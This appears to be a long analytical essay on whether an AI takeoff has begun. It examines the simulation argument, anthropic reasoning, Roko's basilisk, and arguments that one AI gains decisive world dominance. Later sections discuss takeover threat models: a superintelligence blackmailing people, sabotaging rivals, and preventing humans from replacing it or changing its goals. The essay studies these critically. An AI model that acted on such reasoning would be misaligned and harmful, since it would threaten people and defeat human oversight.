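Heads of AI companies have declared a takeoff more than once. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". That was four months before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, and nothing in the public index distinguished that summer from the year before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had more evidence in September 2026, when he argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and asked the industry to slow down. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from her colleagues' investigation that Anthropic had probably passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

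Some claims that no takeoff has begun have also held up poorly. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi argued in November 2025 that the curve of AI progress showed no turning point. He drew the curve by using a scaling law to convert growth in training computing into expected performance, so it cannot show acceleration from better algorithms, whether people or AI systems discover them. He also cited shrinking gains on MMLU, but gains on that test have to shrink eventually because no model can score above 100 percent.

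Klainerman's own denial concerns a higher standard. He accepts that AI systems can modify their own software and even improve the algorithms that train them, but he compares this to chemists making many of the parts of a living cell, which nobody has assembled into a cell that keeps itself alive. He also doubts that systems which optimise goals set by people can produce new scientific frameworks. Anthropic replies to such objections that new frameworks arrive years apart, and that progress in between comes mostly from trying things and fixing what breaks, which Claude does well. If Anthropic is right, AI can speed up research for years before anyone learns whether it could invent the next framework.

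The recent mathematical results divide people in the same way. noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has suddenly become very good at, because both reward persistent work on many neglected problems. Klainerman sees AI's proofs as achievements within existing frameworks. Patel's comparison is plausible for the parts of AI research where a computer can check the answer, but checking a proof takes far less computing than testing a new way of training large models.

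Both sides also accept that AI progress is getting more expensive. According to noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and they infer that ideas are getting harder to find. This corresponds to a positive σ in Burtsev's formula, and every model of the loop allows for it. Rising costs count against self-sustaining growth only if they outpace the help AI gives. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures also put it below the threshold, but by a factor of less than two.

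So Naam and METR can both be right, because AI may have made Anthropic's research much faster while the loop remains too weak to sustain further acceleration. On the definition used here, METR's findings make it more likely than not that a takeoff has begun at Anthropic, though only METR and the company have seen the underlying evidence. No public measurement shows that R is above 1 anywhere, and a takeoff with R below 1 would not by itself produce the long growth that the singularity premise requires.

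### What to watch for

If the loop amplifies itself, Anthropic's pace should keep rising, from twice the old rate to three or four times, even if staff and chips grow no faster than before. If AI has instead given research a single large boost, the pace should stay near twice the old rate. A rise to 2.5 times would do little to distinguish the two cases, because that figure is within METR's current confidence interval.

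The public index allows a check without confidential data. At 15 points a year, the best score would rise from 167 in September 2026 to about 175 in March 2027. If the whole field moved at twice that pace, it would reach about 182. A score near 175 would not disprove an acceleration inside Anthropic, but it would be hard to reconcile with one once the company had released the models on which METR based its estimate.

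Neither check identifies the cause. To find it, a company could randomly assign research teams to use either its newest model or one from a year earlier, then compare their progress after several months. This would measure how much better AI speeds up research, which Burtsev considers the main missing quantity. Survey respondents can only guess at it. The teams would have to keep their discoveries separate, or the slower ones would benefit from the faster ones' work.

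Companies could also publish how much computing they need to reach a fixed level of performance. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI released a record of how the perplexity of its models had improved in pretraining, the initial phase of training on large amounts of text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI proposed it as a common measure of pace, but by itself it doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger training runs. If companies also published the computing used for each run and the number of researchers, the record would show whether the same number of people and chips achieves more each year, and whether that gain is growing.

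## Arguments that count simulated minds and future observers

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument concerns ancestor simulations, in which a civilization simulates its own history in detail, including conscious people. Bostrom's 2003 paper concludes that at least one of three statements is true:

- Almost no civilization at our level ever becomes able to run ancestor simulations.
- Almost none of the civilizations that become able to run them do so in significant numbers.
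- Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) stresses that the argument does not show which of its three statements is true. He gives the third, that we are living in a simulation, a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a number.

The conclusion follows from a simple fraction. Let f be the share of civilizations that become able to run ancestor simulations and choose to do so, and let N be the average number that each of these runs. If every simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the share of people who live in simulations is

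fN / (fN + 1)

Suppose one civilization in ten becomes able to run simulations and one in a hundred of those does so, which makes f 0.001. If each runs ten simulations (N = 10), about 1 percent of all people are simulated. With a thousand the share is half, and with a million it is 99.9 percent. When N is very large, the share stays low only if f is close to zero, which is the case the first two statements describe.

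The formula can fail when civilizations differ greatly in size. Suppose one civilization in a hundred runs a thousand simulations but had a billion people in its history, while each of the others had 100 billion. The formula gives the share of people who are simulated as 91 percent, but the actual share is 9 percent. In 2011 Bostrom and M. Kulczycki published a patch for this problem.

Bostrom turns the fraction into a probability using what he calls a bland indifference principle. If 99 percent of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we can't tell from our experience which group we belong to, we should assign a 99 percent probability to being simulated. Critics object that we might live in a very early generation, before anyone has created the simulated people. Bostrom agrees that we might, but points out that if everyone guessed that they did, almost everyone would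 be wrong.

### How much processing power the argument needs

Bostrom estimates the number of operations needed to simulate all human mental history by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years per life, 30 million seconds per year, and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second for each brain. He gets 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. His inputs give about fifteen times as much, a difference that only four more doublings of computing power would cover. The planet-mass computer he describes, at 10⁴² operations per second, could simulate all of that history in a tiny fraction of a second.

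A much slower computer would also work, because the simulation doesn't have to finish in a second. For a rough count of the doublings required, suppose the world's AI chips together match 30 million of Nvidia's H100s, or 3 × 10²² operations per second. If this estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, each entry in the table changes by 3.3 doublings.

| Goal | Operations per second | Doublings from today | Years at one doubling every seven months | Years at one every two years |
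|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human mental history in one year (low estimate) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10 | 6 | 20 |
| All human mental history in one year (high estimate) | 3 × 10²⁸ | 20 | 12 | 40 |
| Planet-mass computer | 10⁴² | 65 | 38 | 130 |

The argument works equally well with either growth rate. Even if processing power doubled only every fifty years, a civilization would reach the last row in about 3,250 years. Slower growth gives a civilization more time to destroy itself. If the risk of that were one in a thousand each year, 96 percent of civilizations would survive 38 years, 88 percent would survive 130, and only 4 percent would survive 3,250. But if one in a hundred of that 4 percent ran a million simulations, more than 99 percent of all people would still live in simulations.

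A low ceiling on processing power or a prohibitive cost would weaken the argument more. At the H100's efficiency, a simulation requiring 10³⁶ operations would use as much electricity as the world now consumes in about 6,500 years. If chips never improved, few civilizations would run even one. The smallest improvement considered earlier under Landauer's limit, 2,400-fold, would reduce the electricity needed to less than three years' worth, and the largest would reduce it to about four hours' worth. The argument is therefore compatible with the physical limits on efficiency if Bostrom's estimate of the operations required is roughly right.

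The argument does not require a takeoff, but a takeoff could be evidence about its three statements. Bostrom notes that if our civilization came close to technological maturity with no danger in sight, the first statement would become less likely and the other two more likely. Anyone who assumes that a singularity will happen and that people like us will survive it has already rejected the first statement for our own case.

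### What it would cost to simulate physics

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), the astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that simulating our universe would take a prohibitive amount of energy in any universe with our physics. He starts from the holographic principle, an idea from black hole physics that a region's surface area limits how much information it can contain. He then calculates the minimum energy needed to encode that much information in a computer as cold as empty space, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

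| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information in bits | Energy to encode it | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules | 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³³ cm | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 3 × 10⁵² joules | About half the mass of a star cluster, turned into energy |
| A coarser Earth | 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ cm | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ | 4 × 10²⁸ joules | The Sun's output for two minutes |

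The coarser simulation of Earth must still be detailed enough to account for neutrinos, particles that pass through the whole planet. Physicists have detected some with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, and according to Vazza, a simulation coarser than their wavelength would contradict these observations. An advanced civilization might have enough energy to store this simulation, but running it is much harder. Light crosses the smallest cell in about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, so one simulated second takes more than 10³¹ steps. Vazza calculates that even a black hole used as a computer would need geologically long times to complete them.

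Vazza's figures are much larger than Bostrom's because almost all of the computation in his simulation goes into matter that nobody is looking at. Simulating eight billion brains at 10¹⁷ operations per second each takes about 10²⁷ operations for each second of their lives. Vazza's coarser simulation of the Earth takes about 4 × 10⁸², even if each bit needs only one operation per step.

Bostrom answers that a simulation only has to look real to the people inside it. The computer can leave out the interior of the Earth, represent distant galaxies crudely, and fill in details when somebody examines them, as video games do. If a simulated physicist noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit her memory or restart from an earlier point. Simplified simulations would also take far fewer resources than complete ones, so the simulators could run many more of them. Even if complete simulations are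 possible, a simulated person would therefore probably live in a simplified one.

Vazza concedes that his limits do not rule out a simulation of one person's brain in which everything else is a hallucination. But he thinks that many people can share a consistent experience only if the computer has a consistent model of their world, and that physical experiments quickly make this model as demanding to run as his simulated Earth. Edge and Brown (2026) responded in a journal commentary. In their blog post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza asserts this escalation without arguing for it. They think a simulation needs consistency only where someone checks. After the commentary appeared, Vazza (2026) wrote on social media that he stood by his result.

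The reply is convincing for neutrinos, because the simulated physicists see a detector's readings, and a program can generate plausible readings without tracking every particle through the Earth. It is less convincing for devices whose results people can check independently, an exception Bostrom allowed in 2003. If a simulated engineer runs a long calculation on a simulated chip and compares the answer with another machine's, the simulators generally have to do the calculation. Today's AI chips would add little to the total computation, since their 3 × 10²² operations per second are a small fraction of the 10²⁷ needed for the brains. But if the chips' total capacity doubles every seven months, then in less than nine years, after about fifteen doublings, simulating them would take as much computation as simulating all the people.

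Exponential growth after takeoff would greatly increase the computing power needed to simulate our world. Bostrom expects that simulators could intervene when a simulated civilization used too much computing power, or end the simulation. Most simulated civilizations would then never run simulations of their own. This is a problem for anyone who uses the singularity premise to argue that we live in a simulation and then predicts centuries of exponential growth for us. If we do live in a simulation, that growth also depends on the simulators' willingness to supply the computing power.

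One could also avoid Vazza's limits by supposing that the simulators live in a universe with different physics. He varied the fundamental constants at random and found combinations that would make simulating the coarser Earth feasible. But our estimates of future processing power depend on our own physics, so we can't use them to count simulations in such a universe. Some critics think this problem undermines Bostrom's argument from the start, because a simulated person has no reason to trust measurements made inside a simulation. Bostrom replies that if we are in a simulation, the third statement is true, and if we are not, our measurements are genuine and the argument proceeds as before. This reply supports the conclusion that one of the three statements is true, but it doesn't help us decide how probable each one is.

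### Whether simulated people would be conscious

Besides processing power, the argument needs substrate independence, the assumption that a mind can exist in materials other than living tissue as long as the right processes take place. If a computer that reproduced everything a brain does had no experiences, we could not be simulated people of this kind, however many there were, because we know that we have experiences.

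The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) thinks that substrate independence is a matter of degree and that there is not much of it, so experiences like ours probably could not exist in a variety of non-biological forms. Alexander Lerchner, in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), argues that symbolic computation is not an intrinsic physical process and that AI can therefore simulate consciousness without having it. Many other philosophers hold that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness, and nobody has a test that would settle the question. On Bostrom's principle, someone who gives substrate independence a 40 percent chance should give at most a 40 percent chance to being a simulated person, even if the rest of the argument is certain.

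The philosopher Barry Dainton tries to do without the assumption that a computer simulation of a mind would be conscious. Future people could feed artificial experiences of the past to biological brains, including their own, and such brains would be conscious on anyone's view. But each simulated life would then occupy a real brain, so the number of simulated lives would depend on how many brains a civilization could maintain or was willing to use. Bostrom's planet-mass computer would no longer guarantee that this number is enormous.

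### Why most minds may not be superintelligent

In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Toby Pereira (2017) counts minds to argue against the singularity premise. If people create superintelligent AI, he expects many such minds to follow and to account for most of the consciousness that ever exists. Being human would then make us very unusual. Since we should expect to be fairly typical, he concludes that people will probably not create superintelligent AI.

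His argument develops Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, according to which you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you might have been. To see how it works, imagine two possible histories that seem equally likely before you know who you are:

- In the human history, there are ten humans and no other minds.
- In the AI history, there are ten humans and 990 superintelligent minds.

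You then discover that you are human. A random mind is certain to be human in the human history but has only a 1 percent chance of being human in the AI history. Your discovery is therefore a hundred times as probable in the human history, so the probability of the AI history falls from 50 percent to about 1 percent.

With realistic numbers, the effect could be very large. If you began with 90 percent confidence in the AI history, and humans made up only a millionth of all minds in it, your confidence would fall to about one in 110,000 without any new evidence about chips or AI research.

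Pereira defends this kind of reasoning with an example from cosmology. In some theories, random fluctuations in an eternal universe produce isolated brains, known as Boltzmann brains, which eventually outnumber brains that evolved. If such a theory were true, we would be extremely unusual observers, and some physicists count this against it. Pereira also borrows an example from John Leslie, in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 others receive them several centuries later. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, because if everyone with an emerald did so, 5,000 would win and three would lose.

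Leslie's example shows that people who do not yet exist can matter to a bet. But both of his groups are certain to exist eventually, whereas in Pereira's case we don't know whether the second group ever will. Suppose a fair coin decides between the human history and the AI history, and the ten humans always bet on the human history. Over many repetitions, half of their bets succeed. Counting winners among the humans therefore doesn't support the 99 percent probability that self-sampling assigns to the human history in this example.

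### Who belongs in the reference class

The figure also depends on including superintelligent minds in the reference class. If the class contains only humans, you were certain to be human in either history, and the probability of the AI history stays at 50 percent. The same happens if the class contains everyone who is unsure whether superintelligent AI will ever exist, since superintelligent minds would know the answer and so be excluded.

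Pereira chooses the widest class, all conscious observers in all of space and time, to explain why we are humans rather than other conscious beings. But this class contains animals, which far outnumber us. If there were 1,000 mice for every human, a random observer would have about a one in a thousand chance of being human, so we would already be very unusual.

Pereira responds by weighting each moment of a mind's experience by the amount of consciousness in it. If a human had 10,000 times as much consciousness as a mouse, a random sample of consciousness would be human 91 percent of the time. He suggests that a measure such as Φ, from integrated information theory, might provide the weights. He admits it is an open question whether humans have enough consciousness to outweigh the other animals.

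This is a serious weakness because he introduces the weights to make humans typical despite the animals and then uses our typicality as evidence about AI. Without an independent measure, we could also conclude that humans are not typical and that the sampling assumption fails for the widest class. The argument also assumes that superintelligent AI would be conscious. If Godfrey-Smith or Lerchner is right about machines, superintelligent systems might be numerous without adding any observers.

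The simulation argument depends less on the choice of reference class. Bostrom compares only people whose experiences are like ours, and they can't tell from those experiences whether they are simulated. But we can tell that we are not superintelligent, so a reader can accept Bostrom's principle of indifference and reject Pereira's much broader sampling assumption.

### Counting your existence as evidence

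Another objection comes from the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence for theories with more observers. The AI history has 1,000 observers and the human history has ten, so your existence multiplies the odds of the AI history over the human one by 100. Learning that you are human then divides those odds by 100, which returns the probability to 50 percent. The two effects cancel whatever the numbers are. If the AI history had a million superintelligent minds, both factors would be larger but still equal.

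The effects do not cancel for simulated people. Suppose a third history contains ten humans and 990 simulated humans with the same kind of experiences. Learning that you have human experiences doesn't count against this history, because everyone in it has them. The table compares each of the two larger histories with the history of only ten humans.

| Assumption | Probability of the history with 990 superintelligent minds | Probability of the history with 990 simulated humans |
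|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among all conscious minds | 1% | 50% |
| Self-sampling among minds with human experiences | 50% | 50% |
| Self-indication | 50% | 99% |

The self-indication assumption thus removes Pereira's objection to superintelligence and makes simulations more likely. But Bostrom rejects it because of the "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment, in which it supports advice that most people find absurd. Physicists have two equally plausible theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher tells them not to run the experiment that would decide between the theories, because their existence already makes the one with more observers a trillion times as likely.

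Self-sampling also has strange results. Bostrom imagines Adam and Eve deciding whether to have a child who would begin a line of billions of descendants. If they count as random members of all humanity, they are very unlikely to be the first two of billions, so they may conclude that Eve will almost certainly not become pregnant, whatever they know about biology. Pereira's argument has the same form, with engineers in place of Adam and Eve and superintelligent minds in place of their descendants. Since each assumption leads to conclusions that are hard to believe, his argument is a poor reason to change the probability of the singularity premise by much.

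The argument concerns the final level of capability and the total amount of consciousness that follows, so even if it succeeded, it would not count against a takeoff or exponential growth as such. Processing power could grow for centuries without affecting the argument if the machines were unconscious. A conscious superintelligence could also exist without making us unusual if it disappeared before its experiences outweighed those of all humans.

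The simulation argument suggests another way that superintelligence could exist and we could still be typical. Suppose a civilization contains ten original humans, 90 superintelligent minds and 9,900 simulated humans. If every mind counts equally, 99 percent have human experiences, so our being human is no evidence against such a future. If each superintelligent mind has a thousand times as much consciousness as a human, the human share falls to about 10 percent, and we are still only mildly unusual.

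## Roko's basilisk and arguments about one dominant AI

Unlike the simulation argument, Roko's basilisk depends on the goals of one particular AI. So does the fear that a machine built to make paperclips will use up the world to make them. Both arguments assume that a single system gains power over everyone else, which fast growth alone does not guarantee.

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a user called Roko posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roko was considering Yudkowsky's proposal for a benevolent AI that would do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Such an AI could save many lives, so the sooner it existed the better. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish people who had known about the risk of human extinction but had not given all their spare income to reduce it. If they foresaw the punishment, they would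 give more and the AI would arrive sooner. The basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and the argument is named after it because reading the argument would supposedly put the reader in danger.

Roko was arguing against building an AI that would punish people for not helping to create it, as Rob Bensinger points out in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). When another user objected that threats of torture would bring out a mob with pitchforks, not donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Many retellings reverse his conclusion. The Conversation, for example, presents a choice between helping to create an all-powerful AI and risking eternal punishment.

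The argument has four premises:

1. A superintelligence will exist.
2. It will be able to punish people of our time, if necessary by reconstructing them as simulations.
3. It will gain something if people expected the punishment before it existed.
4. People who know the argument can foresee what the AI will do, and will act differently as a result.

If all four are true, anyone who has heard of the AI and doesn't help it is in danger. Roko saw this as a reason to change the AI's design, but someone who thought the AI was inevitable might see it as a reason to help.

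### What growth contributes to the argument

The singularity premise makes it likely that a superintelligence will exist, and it accounts for much of the superintelligence's power to punish people. A civilization that could simulate all human history could simulate one tormented person with very little of its computing power.

Processing power can't replace lost information, however. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile account of the affair, objects that an accurate copy of a dead person would require data that no longer exists. An AI that had only someone's forum posts could simulate a person who might have written them, but many different people might have written the same posts. The AI would not need to reconstruct anyone who was still alive, so the date of the takeoff matters. Most people who read Roko's post in 2010 would still be alive in 2035, but none would be in 2200.

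The threat also depends on whether people identify with their simulated copies. RationalWiki notes that someone who doesn't has no selfish reason to fear a copy's torture, so the AI would gain nothing by torturing it. A person might still pity the copy or suspect that they already are the copy, but more computing power cannot cause either reaction.

Growth also doesn't support the premises about motive and foresight. Faster computers make punishment easier, but an AI that gains nothing from punishing people still has no reason to do it.

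### Why carry out the threat?

The most common objection to the basilisk is that by the time the AI exists, people have already donated or failed to donate, so punishing them would use resources without changing what they did. This objection follows from causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best effects.

Roko relied on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's rival to causal decision theory. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because a defector gets more whatever the other player does. But if you play against an exact copy of yourself, you will both make the same choice, so you will each get either $10 or $1,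 and cooperating is better. Timeless decision theory takes such connections between choices into account, even when neither choice causes the other.

The same reasoning seems to allow blackmail across time. Suppose Alice has the complete program of Bob, an AI that somebody will build after her death. She reads in it that Bob will harm people she cares about unless she leaves him money. If the program contained no such threat, she would know that too and keep the money. Bob therefore benefits from being an AI that carries out its threats, even though he does not exist when Alice decides.

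Everything depends on Alice's ability to read the program. Let s be the amount by which the AI's actual policy of punishing raises the probability that a person helps. Let G be the value of that help to the AI, C the cost of a punishment, and h the probability that the person helps under the threat. Punishing is then a better policy than not punishing only if

sG > (1 − h)C

If the help is worth a million times the resources a punishment uses, and half of the people help, s has to be above one in two million for the policy to succeed. But if people can't tell an AI that will punish them from one that won't, s is zero, and the policy fails however few resources punishment uses. If the threat mainly creates opponents, as it did in Roko's own case, s is negative.

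Yudkowsky's main reply, from 2014, amounts to saying that s is zero. The AI would benefit if people believed in the punishment, but it would benefit even more if they believed in it and the AI then didn't carry it out. To remove that option, a person would need to know in detail how the AI makes decisions, and Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth did. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a LessWrong moderator's guide for anxious readers, compares the task to simulating the AI in enough detail to make a specific deal with it, which the moderator wouldn't try without at least a planet-sized brain.

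An anonymous LessWrong essay of April 2026, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, defends a version in which the AI only has to want to exist in as many possible worlds as it can, and need not be benevolent. The essay answers the objection about wasted resources by suggesting the AI could carry out its threat in a small, randomly chosen fraction of those worlds. This lowers C, and rapid growth in processing power would lower it further, so even a very small s might be enough.

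Fear of the basilisk may raise h, but it does not show that s is above zero. The defender cites the many people who remain deeply disturbed even after reading the objections, but they are disturbed because they read about the basilisk on the internet, and they would be just as disturbed if no future AI ever punished anyone. Nobody can prove that s is exactly zero, since a rough guess about a future AI might be slightly better than chance, but the defender would still have to show that the threat would create more helpers than opponents.

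People can also remove the incentive to threaten them by refusing to give in. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two people who must agree on how to divide $10 or both get nothing. If one demands $6, the other can accept with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, so the greedy player would have done better to ask for half. The drawback is that both players sometimes get nothing. Refusing to give in is a reasonable strategy, but nobody has yet proved which decision theories resist blackmail in general.

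### Rival AIs with opposite demands

Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God because we lose little by believing and might gain an infinite reward. The standard reply is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward. Likewise, a second AI might punish everyone who had helped the basilisk. Helping the basilisk would then reduce one danger and increase another, so people could not use the threat to decide what to do unless they knew which AI was more likely.

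The 2026 defence answers that the comparison with Pascal is unfair because the basilisk could arise on Earth within decades, so we can know something about it. It also suggests that rival AIs could coordinate instead of making conflicting threats, since timeless decision theory is meant to solve coordination problems.

The singularity premise makes a superintelligence more probable than an arbitrary god, but it raises the probability of the basilisk and its rivals alike. If evidence about AI progress doubles the probability of both, the balance between their threats stays the same. Coordination among the AIs doesn't help a defender of the basilisk argument much either, because nobody knows what the AIs would agree on, and they might agree to leave humans alone.

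Andrew Critch argues in *Acausal normalcy* that an agreement of roughly that kind is likely. He thinks people worry too much about a deal with one particular blackmailer. Any civilization or AI able to bargain with others it will never meet could bargain with very many of them, so it would do better to work out which norms most of them would accept. He expects these to include respect for boundaries, such as not entering someone's home or another civilization's territory without consent. Torturing copies of people would probably violate such a norm. The defender replies that the norms might protect only minds sophisticated enough to take part in the bargaining, which would exclude humans. Critch strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover or obey the norms, so his argument makes the basilisk less plausible but does not rule it out.

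The basilisk must also have no rival strong enough to restrain it. Roko assumed this by making it a "singleton", a single AI in control of the world.

### How the forum reacted

Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post within hours, called him an idiot and banned the topic for about five years. He left a notice saying that the post had caused psychological damage to some readers, and Roko had mentioned one person with nightmares. The ban made the basilisk famous. In 2014 *Slate* described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by it, and other outlets repeated that the users believed the argument.

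Bensinger finds no evidence for this beyond the ban itself. Other users rejected Roko's reasoning at once, but the ban kept them from explaining why. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had considered the argument obviously wrong but feared that someone might find a variant that worked. He saw no reason to let such an idea spread, since he thought knowing about it could only hurt people. He also admitted that he had reacted foolishly.

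The argument frightens some people. According to the moderator's guide, a worried new user turned up about once a month, though the moderator also knew roughly a hundred people who took bargaining of this kind seriously without being afraid of it. The guide suggests that long explanations rarely help, and recommends sleep, exercise, talking to a friend and, if the anxiety persists, seeing a therapist. The 2026 defence scored minus eight points in the forum's voting system, which suggests that LessWrong's users still reject the argument.

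The anthropologist Beth Singler studied the episode as an example of implicit religion, in which commitments people consider secular take a religious form. Her article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018) traces how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments and examines how people came to see the expected singularity as a being with intentions. She finds this notable in a community that sees rationality as opposed to religion.

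Singler did not set out to judge whether the argument is valid, and its resemblance to religion cannot settle that, because an argument can sound like a sermon about hell and still have true premises. But if people find the basilisk compelling because it follows a familiar religious pattern, their conviction is poor evidence that the argument is sound. Her reading applies to the singularity as an agent that rewards and punishes. The claim that processing power will double every year after takeoff does not, by itself, require such an agent.

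### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom's argument for a single dominant AI requires rapid self-improvement but no threats against people in the past. In Benthall's reconstruction, an AI improves its own intelligence because intelligence is useful for almost any goal. If this leads to an intelligence explosion, the AI is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological superiority "to achieve complete world domination". Its goals then determine the future, and they are unlikely to match ours.

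The standard illustration is a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. Harming people is not its goal, but they use matter and energy that could go into paperclips. In *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), the system is several orders of magnitude more intelligent than all of humanity combined, so nobody can stop it, and it turns the observable universe into paperclips. The story leaves out other AIs. If a rival with different goals were almost as capable, the paperclip maker would have to fight it or make a deal with it.

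Whether there is such a rival depends on how far ahead the leader gets. If two developers follow the same exponential curve, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(lead/doubling time). In the table, a follower is always six months behind the leader.

| How both developers grow | Leader's advantage at the start | After 1 year | After 1.9 years | After 1.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly, with a first doubling of one year | 2 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
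| Exponentially, doubling every year | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Exponentially, doubling every month | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Singularly (m = 2), reaching infinity after 2 years | 1.25 | 1.5 | 6 | 51 |

The leader's advantage is a constant factor under exponential growth, but under singular growth it rises without limit, mostly at the very end. In the last row, it reaches 64 only about three days before the formula gives infinity, and by then real growth would probably have stopped following the formula.

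Benthall thinks Bostrom is committed to the claim that exponential growth in intelligence leads to a decisive advantage, and Benthall provisionally accepts it. The table shows that exponential growth alone does not guarantee such an advantage. If two AIs both double in intelligence every year, the one that started six months earlier is only 41 percent ahead, even after growing a millionfold in twenty years. For a six-month lead to put it a thousand times ahead, the doubling time would have to be about 18 days.

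Takeoff can widen the gap between a leader and a follower, even if growth is exponential before and after it. Suppose capability doubles every year before takeoff and every month afterwards, and the leader takes off six months before the follower. When the leader takes off, it is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Three months later the ratio is about 9.5, because the leader has doubled three times while the follower is still growing at the old pace. By the time the follower takes off, the ratio has reached 64, and it stays there. The dangerous period for the follower is therefore between the two takeoffs.

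The gap keeps widening if the follower never reaches the leader's growth rate. If the leader doubles every six months and the follower every twelve, the ratio between them doubles each year and grows about a thousandfold in ten years. An author who assumes a lasting difference in growth rates has to explain why the follower can't adopt the methods that made the leader fast.

A ceiling on growth has the opposite effect because it lets the follower catch up. Suppose both developers double every month and the leader reaches the ceiling after 24 doublings. At that point, two years in, the leader still has its 64-fold advantage. Three months later the advantage is eightfold, and after another three months the two are equal. The leader therefore has to use its advantage before then.

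### Copying, buying and catching up

A follower need not repeat all of the leader's work. If it can learn the leader's methods within two months, by hiring staff, stealing files or studying released products, its effective delay falls from six months to two. With monthly doubling, the leader's advantage falls from a factor of 64 to a factor of 4. But if capability doubled every week, a two-month delay would leave the follower behind by a factor of more than 400, so copying would have to be faster to keep the gap small.

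The follower may also buy access to the leader's systems and use them for its own research. The leader can refuse to sell, but then it gives up revenue that could pay for more chips. Refusing is most plausible if the takeoff is so short that the leader can manage without new customers. If the takeoff lasts several years, the leader would probably have to sell its services to finance its growth.

Bottlenecks can help a follower too. If both developers are waiting for the same factories to produce chips, the leader cannot move ahead just by designing better ones. A bottleneck protects the follower less if the leader has already bought most of the supply.

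Defenders of Bostrom's argument can answer that a dominant AI would try to stop others from catching up. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites his claim that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. By the same reasoning, it would sabotage its rivals. This could make a temporary lead permanent, but only if the lead was large enough for the sabotage to succeed.

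### Capability and power

A system that is 64 times as capable as its nearest competitor doesn't automatically have 64 times the power. In chess, for example, a program with 64 times its opponent's processing power has odds of about 12 to 1 at the historical rate, so the opponent still takes about one point in thirteen. In a conflict between developers, each side also has allies, factories, weapons and laws, none of which grow at the same rate as its software.

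Followers can also combine their AI labour. If the leader has 1.4 times as much as each of its competitors, any two of them together have more than it does. If it has 64 times as much, a coalition needs 65 members to exceed it. Adding up labour this way is of little use if the leader's systems can solve problems that no number of weaker systems could.

The best defence of the step from capability to power is that a small advantage might be enough if one of the relevant abilities has a threshold. Benthall lists the abilities that Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, which include hacking, social manipulation, strategizing and technology research. An AI only slightly better than its rivals at finding flaws in computers could shut them all down if it found a flaw that they shared. But a leader 64 times ahead might find no such flaw. Nobody knows how much power a given lead in capability would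 bring, so an author who predicts world domination from a growth curve has left out a step.

Even an AI with overwhelming power might not take everything at once. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) compares such an AI to rulers and raiders who live off weaker people. Unrestrained plunder drives people away and reduces future income, so a greedy but far-sighted AI has a reason to leave them something. The paper extends the argument to an AI with no long-term stake in humanity, arguing that it "cannot steal that which does not yet exist".

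This restraint lasts only as long as people produce something that serves the AI's goal and that it can't make itself with fewer resources. In many versions of the singularity premise, machines take over the research, the factories and the power plants. At that stage, a paperclip maker would lose nothing by using up its human suppliers.

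## Putting a probability on the premise and carrying it through an argument

Thorstad calls the singularity premise an extraordinary claim, meaning that it has a low prior probability (the probability we should give it before looking at the specific evidence). He thinks its advocates need to give many excellent reasons to expect growth that lasts until machines surpass us by as much as we surpass mice. He doesn't think it is enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that our evidence fails to rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it.

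The lower the prior, the stronger the evidence has to be to reach the same probability. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. It raises a prior of 10 percent to 53 percent, but a prior of 0.1 percent to only 1 percent. Two people who agree about the strength of all the evidence can therefore still disagree about the premise, because they started with different priors.

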